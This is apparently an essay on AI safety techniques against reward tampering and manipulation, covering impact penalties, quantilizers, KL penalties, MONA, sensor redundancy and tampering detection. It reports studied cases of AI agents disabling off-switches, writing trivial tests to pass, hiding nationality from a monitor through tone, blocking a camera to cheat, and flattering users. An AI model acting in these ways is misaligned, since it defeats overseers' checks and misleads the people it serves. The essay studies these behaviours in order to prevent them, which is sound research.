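Harm that would have happened anyway can escape the penalty too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. In the burning building, the mother will probably die if the agent does nothing, so an explosion that kills her a few minutes earlier removes few states that would have remained reachable for long. An otherwise careful agent with this flaw would behave carelessly in emergencies.

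### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most future reward it could collect from the i-th of these functions after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. If r is the reward for the task and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent maximises

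r(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

The extra functions don't need to resemble what the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one gridworld five were enough to prevent the side effect. They think this works because an action that ruins one goal usually affects many others.

One example shows how the method can miss a delayed effect. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only extra function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step's reward counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would give 250. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about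 0.003, far too little to outweigh a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

A version that followed both alternatives for nine steps left the switch alone and behaved well in the other four gridworlds. The penalty had to cover gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to pursue its goals. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch.

The method would count the new abilities an agent gains from an inspector who will do whatever it asks. It would mostly miss a lie that obtains one signature, or a warmed bead, because the agent could do much the same things afterwards as before. If the comparison stops tomorrow, the method would also miss a remark that changes what someone does next week. If the penalty for an action jumps when the designers extend the comparison further into the future, the original comparison was too short.

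The designers also have to choose λ. In these tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the extra goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent works. It limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run by using conformal methods. These are statistical techniques that can guarantee an error rate from a limited number of observations. This improves on guessing λ, but a low rate of bad outcomes can still include one disaster. And if the adjustment relies on people or instruments to recognise bad outcomes, an agent that causes a false reading will have a bad outcome counted as a good one.

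Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's abilities, which may differ from people's. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose making people's long-term power the AI's objective. The AI would maximise it softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best one. They suggest this might be safer than giving an AI a direct utility function.

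### Choosing among ordinary actions

A *quantilizer* limits optimisation further. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The argument is short.

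1. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up the rest, so it takes an action of base probability p(a) with a probability of at most p(a)/q.
2. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. If harm is never negative, multiplying every probability by at most 1/q multiplies the sum by at most 1/q.

If tampering occurs in one in a million cases of ordinary behaviour and q is 0.001, the quantilizer tampers in at most one in a thousand cases. It reaches that limit only if all the tampering actions score in the top 0.1%. A maximiser would tamper every time if tampering scored highest.

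The guarantee covers both altered decisions and false readings, and nobody has to define either. But it is useful only if harm is rare in the base distribution. If landlords cheat at 5% of inspections and q is 0.01, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A quantilizer based on ordinary human behaviour might flatter and tell small lies freely, because people often do both.

*When to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee also assumes that effects missing from the score can be bad but not good. Suppose rescuers sometimes break things and sometimes warn the neighbours, and neither affects the score. The harms and benefits may balance in ordinary behaviour, but the highest-scoring rescues may be those in which nobody stops to warn anyone. If such unscored harms and benefits have no limit, only imitating ordinary behaviour exactly gives any guarantee.

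Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If each decision has a one in a thousand chance of tampering, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 independent decisions is 63%. A quantilizer does much worse if it chooses each step of a plan separately. With q at 0.1, choosing ten steps this way can make a particular plan up to ten billion times as likely, raising its probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred. Choosing among whole plans avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimisation.

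An audit can reveal an unsafe base. If the bound is one in a thousand, auditors who examine 3,000 independent decisions should find at most three cases of tampering on average. They would find ten or more in only about one in a thousand audits, so ten cases would be strong evidence that ordinary behaviour was less honest than the designers assumed.

### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models already use a restraint of this kind. In RLHF, they commonly maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the base model. The policy that maximises this quantity gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(reward/β).

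Suppose the base model succeeds honestly once in a hundred attempts, for a reward of 1, and tampers once in a million, for a reward of 2. With β at 0.2, the trained model tampers about 1.5% as often as it succeeds honestly. With β at 0.1, it tampers more than twice as often as it succeeds honestly. Unlike a quantilizer, this method sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become.

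*When to use quantilization* points out that designs that penalise only the rarity of the chosen action tend to settle on a single action. In the same example, a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1/p) leaves tampering worth about 0.62 and honest success about 0.54, so the agent tampers every time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even the divergence penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. A policy can then get arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the base model, while doing no better than that model at what people want.

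The policy can raise its average reward with little divergence from the base model by producing an enormous error very rarely. Suppose the base model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. If training raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is about 0.15. If training instead raises the probability of a reward above one million to one in 100,000, the average rises by the same 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by even 10 needs a divergence of at least 7.6.

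A changed bit in a sensor's memory can produce errors of this kind, as when one bit added 4,096 votes in Schaerbeek. A judge who can only pass or fail a flat can't produce them, because the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards where they suit the task, but warn that a limit can misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

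If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty does improve results. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that earned extreme rewards. If 1% of replies had used the best of these texts, the divergence would have risen by 13.35 and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, and real errors probably aren't independent of quality. Gao and others had found in earlier experiments that too much optimisation made true performance worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the divergence penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

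The penalty has a more basic weakness for routes through people, because it measures how unusual the model's words are, not what they do to the listener. If the base model would tell a flattering lie one time in ten, telling it every time adds 2.3 to the divergence, whether the listener ignores the lie or changes their vote because of it. In the experiments with simulated users, the harmful replies first appeared through the model's ordinary variation, so they can't have been very unusual. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Laidlaw and others to penalise changes in which situations an agent reaches instead of changes in which actions it takes. This would come closer to measuring the effect on the listener, but heavy-tailed errors can defeat it too.

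If heavy-tailed errors are the problem, the average reward rises while the divergence barely changes, and a few episodes account for most of the gain. Developers should read those episodes first. If the model has instead learned what its judge rewards, the gain may be spread evenly over thousands of replies, and detecting that their quality has stopped improving requires a second judge with better information.

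## Remove the gain from moving the person or the sensor

The landlord warms the thermometer because the council rewards a reading. Penalties on effort or impact leave that reward in place, so he may still be able to earn it with a small manipulation. The council could instead ensure that a false reading or a charmed inspector earns him little or nothing, by changing what counts towards the score, making false acceptances rarer, or making its inspectors harder to sway.

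### No credit for a changed opinion

Suppose a program chooses posts for a news site and its score is the number of clicks. A diagram with three nodes, for the action, the user's opinion and the score, contains two paths:

- action → score
- action → opinion → score

A post may get clicks because readers already like that kind of post, or because it has changed what they like. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose giving credit only for the direct path from post to clicks, not the path through a changed opinion. Let U(a, z) be the score for action a when the reader's opinion is z, and let Z(a) be the opinion that results from a. An ordinary optimiser maximises U(a, Z(a)). A path-specific one maximises U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is a default action, such as showing a random post. Since Z(ā) doesn't depend on a, changing the reader's opinion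 can't raise the score.

Suppose the program has three posts to choose from.

| Post | Clicks if opinions stay the same | Extra clicks from changed opinions | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | 10 | 0 | None |
| Gossip that leaves readers wanting more | 9 | 5 | 5 points |
| Health scare that makes readers distrust doctors | 11 | 0 | 5 points |

An ordinary optimiser chooses the gossip, for 14 clicks. The path-specific optimiser chooses the health scare, for 11, although the health scare changes opinions as much as the gossip does. An optimiser would choose the football report only if its objective subtracted something for changing opinions, say one click per point. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change people's opinions, but it gives the optimiser no reason to avoid changing them. Adding such a reason would take an impact measure, which has the problems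 described earlier.

The method is therefore safe only if side effects on people are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if somebody fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are already subject to many competing influences. But they accept that stability is hard to prove.

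In one example, an agent earns 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 for going the long way round, because the ice cream melts before it arrives. Somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them doesn't raise its score and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path and has no incentive to pull them out.

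Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

The designer also has to estimate what people would have thought after the default action. When influence builds up over several steps, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes a related distinction between removing an incentive and hiding it. If a recommender plans with a model in which its posts can't affect users, influencing them would still help it reach its target in the real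 world, but it doesn't take this into account when planning. A company that then keeps whichever version gets the most real clicks may bring the influence back.

### Scoring the future by the present reward

An agent can also judge future events by the reward function it has now, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, and their example of rocks and diamonds included such an agent. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat it as a special case of their method, in which the reward function is held at its present value. Current-RF optimization does not remove the gain from warming a thermometer's bead, because the current reward function still gives reward for the false reading.

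If the reward comes from a person's preferences, the designer has to decide which version of the person to consult. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a recommender that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates the first conspiracy post at −100, but by the second post he has changed, and he rates that post and each later one at +100. If the recommender adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third post onwards, so converting him increases its reward over any period at least that long.

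Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy thoughts may keep encouraging them, even if the user would have come to question them on their own. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI often did nothing.

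### Approval before the consequences

Some tampering takes several steps, and the early steps are worthwhile only because of a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, removes that later reward from the training of the early steps. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

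Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for being correct. The program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.5. MONA ignores the program's later score when it rewards the tests, so both kinds get 0.9 and trivial tests have no advantage.

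Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests, and its programs scored well on those but badly on better tests that the researchers held back. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the researchers' second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality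 and were about as accurate as possible without it.

In the last experiment, an agent in a small simulated world had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original study's released data that agents cheated in 91.5% of games under ordinary training. Under MONA, they never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9% of games.

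These results depend on approval that ignores outcomes. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues instead based approval of the rewritten loan application on what a fixed copy of the model then decided, the hidden signals came back. The overseer also needs good foresight. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a simple learned one, the best version never cheated but did the job only 11.9% of the time. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that fails this often has little chance to cheat, so his result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

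Under MONA, the agent still gains by making a single step look better to its approver than it is, so MONA can't prevent flattery, which can win approval within one reply. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and others to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply, but warn that judging replies this way encourages schemes with several steps. MONA also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of the day and advised against using MONA on them. That advice may need revising, since agents spent days trying to trick a scorer in July 2026.

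### More sensors, and what they share

If the optimiser still gains from tampering, a designer can try to make the tampering fail. Suppose a sensor falsely reports success once in 1,000 runs. If three such sensors err independently, the probability that all three err in the same run is (10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹. But suppose 1% of errors have a cause that affects all three sensors, such as a power surge. All three then falsely report success with a probability of about 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times higher. Adding a fourth sensor would hardly change this probability, whereas removing half of the shared causes would halve it.

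When an Outcome Pump targets a rescue with a default probability of 10⁻⁹, about half the accepted runs are rescues if the sensors are independent, but only one in ten thousand is with the shared cause. If each sensor misses 1% of real successes, requiring three independent sensors to agree also rejects about 3% of them.

These rates describe accidents, but a planner can look for the shared cause and use it every time, so it matters whether one action can deceive all the sensors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested ways of detecting false data in sensors that monitor pedestrians. Detectors that tested only for statistical irregularities did much worse when the false readings were consistent with one another. Every method was slow to detect a false signal that grew over thirty days, because at any hour it was smaller than the normal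 variation.

It is therefore better to use sensors that respond to different consequences of the event. Three thermometers on one wall are a weaker check than a thermometer and a gas meter, because heating a flat with gas raises the meter reading and holding a lighter to the thermometer doesn't. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a set of test data for medical sensors, relies on a similar idea. An unusual reading may mean that the patient is getting worse, that a sensor has come loose or that somebody has inserted a false value. If the sensors work, a real change in the patient should appear in all of them, after some delay and with some noise.

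Human judges share errors too. Suppose each of three judges approves 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.1% of wrong answers. But if 5% of wrong answers are convincing enough to fool anybody, the panel approves at least 5%, however many judges it has. Participants in Reznik and colleagues' picture experiment agreed strongly, which suggests that people's judgements are often far from independent. Giving the judges different evidence should help more than adding judges. For example, one inspector could read the thermometer while another talks to the tenants, without either knowing what the other has found.

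A review of *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, an online post about the research described next, objects that we can't build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we would want advanced AI to do. This is plausible for a task such as giving good career advice, which nothing like a gas meter can measure.

### Detecting tampering

When every measurement indicates success, a model that predicted those measurements may still contain information about what really happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing whether that information can be extracted. In one, short computer programs describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description includes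 the word "diamond". A robber might take the diamond and leave a rock of the same hardness, while other lines of code falsify the other two measurements.

The detector learns from simple cases where the measurements are known to be right and harder cases where they may be wrong. It must score real successes higher than fake ones. One technique trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, using cases where the measurements disagree, since these may be failed attempts at tampering. The probe learns to recognise traces of such attempts in the model's internal activity, and is then applied to cases where all the measurements agree.

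Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault data, and this one did best on a set of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors. On the most realistic data, programs that pass their tests but may be wrong, every method did poorly, and the simple baselines beat the elaborate techniques. Those data contain no strong traces of failed tampering, and an optimiser that succeeds at its first attempt would leave none either.

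Later work has broadened the search from tampering to any unusual process inside a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that simple detectors sometimes worked very well, but results varied a lot between models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how well a set of trusted examples explains a model's output, and treats a poor explanation as a warning. On a standard test of image models with backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training), it scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. A planted trigger may be easier to detect than tampering that a model discovers by itself.

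Other researchers have tried to make models tell the truth about what they know. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, had the most success with training on general examples that discourage deception and with prompts that encourage honesty. In 2026 Anthropic tested probes trained on easy questions in the hope that they would work on hard ones. The probes did worse when the data had conspicuous features unrelated to truth.

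For programming agents, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat so that software can detect with certainty whether an agent has taken one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts confirmed cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that never passed any would appear never to cheat. Failing the hidden tests doesn't prove cheating, since the program may contain an ordinary mistake.

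A detector can lose its value if developers use it in training, so they should keep at least one detector out of training. *hacktrace* (2026), which trains a monitor to detect cheating in code, warns that optimising against a monitor changes the behaviour it has to detect. The loan experiment may be an example. Its monitor penalised mentions of nationality, and ordinary training produced decisions that used nationality without mentioning it. However, the signals also appeared when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor may not have caused them.

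### Protecting people's judgement

People may still be pushed as a side effect, or by an optimiser whose designers took no precautions. Delay, independent advice and limits on personalised influence could help protect them, but most of the evidence is indirect.

A delay gives a push time to fade. In the model of people near a decision boundary, a push of 0.1 changed about 4% of answers. If its effect halves every day, a three-day wait reduces that to about 0.5%. Kalla and Broockman found that early campaign effects faded, but they studied contact with voters, not a compulsory wait. A delay also makes it harder to gain from timing the push well. It won't help against a false belief that lasts, and it can't be used for urgent decisions, such as those a fire crew makes.

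Independent advice lets someone hear the other side. The contrast between the chatbot and campaign experiments fits the idea that opposing voices protect people, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to prove it. An adviser also needs a separate source of information, because a second plumber who hears only the first plumber's account of a leak may repeat any mistake in it.

Limits on personalised influence could restrict what a system says to each person or which people it singles out. Tailoring arguments added little in the chatbot experiments, so restricting only that might not help much. Singling people out looks more dangerous, given how Williams and colleagues' model treated susceptible users. A company could withhold the kind of written description that revealed who those users were, but a model might infer a real user's character from the conversation.

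### A checklist for an assistant scored by user ratings

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about household repairs. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply, and the company trains the assistant on these ratings.

1. State the target. The specified outcome is a thumbs-up, which users give before they have tried the repair. The company wants the tap to stop leaking.

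2. Choose the cost. Every reply takes about the same energy, so energy is a poor measure. Training strengthens well-rated replies that the model already produces, so count how rarely the untrained model produces each kind of reply.

3. List the routes. The assistant could give correct advice, give wrong advice confidently, praise the user's handiwork, or persuade the user that the tap isn't worth fixing. It could also save any of these for the users who respond to them.

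4. Estimate gain and steerability. Show one group of users a harmless wrong answer and another group the same answer with a compliment. With about 400 users in each, a rise in approval from 40% to 50% would usually be detectable. If correcting the answer raises approval to 55%, the compliment is worth two thirds as much as being right. If the untrained model often pays compliments but seldom solves hard problems, training will probably reinforce the compliments first. Then check whether the compliment works on everybody or only on users whom the model could recognise.

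5. Choose safeguards. Have plumbers rate the advice with the compliments removed, and train on their ratings. If the assistant talks to the same user for weeks, approve each reply on its merits and give no credit for the user's later mood. Withhold any profile of the user's character. For gas or mains electricity, have the assistant send users to a qualified person before they touch anything. Ask users a week later whether the tap still leaks, but keep their answers out of training.

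6. Name the sign of failure. Here it is a rise in ratings with no rise in the share of taps that stop leaking. As the GPT-4o update showed, good ratings alone aren't enough. Averages can also hide harm to a few users. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 300 has a chance of about 0.2%. Somebody who knows about plumbing has to read the sample.
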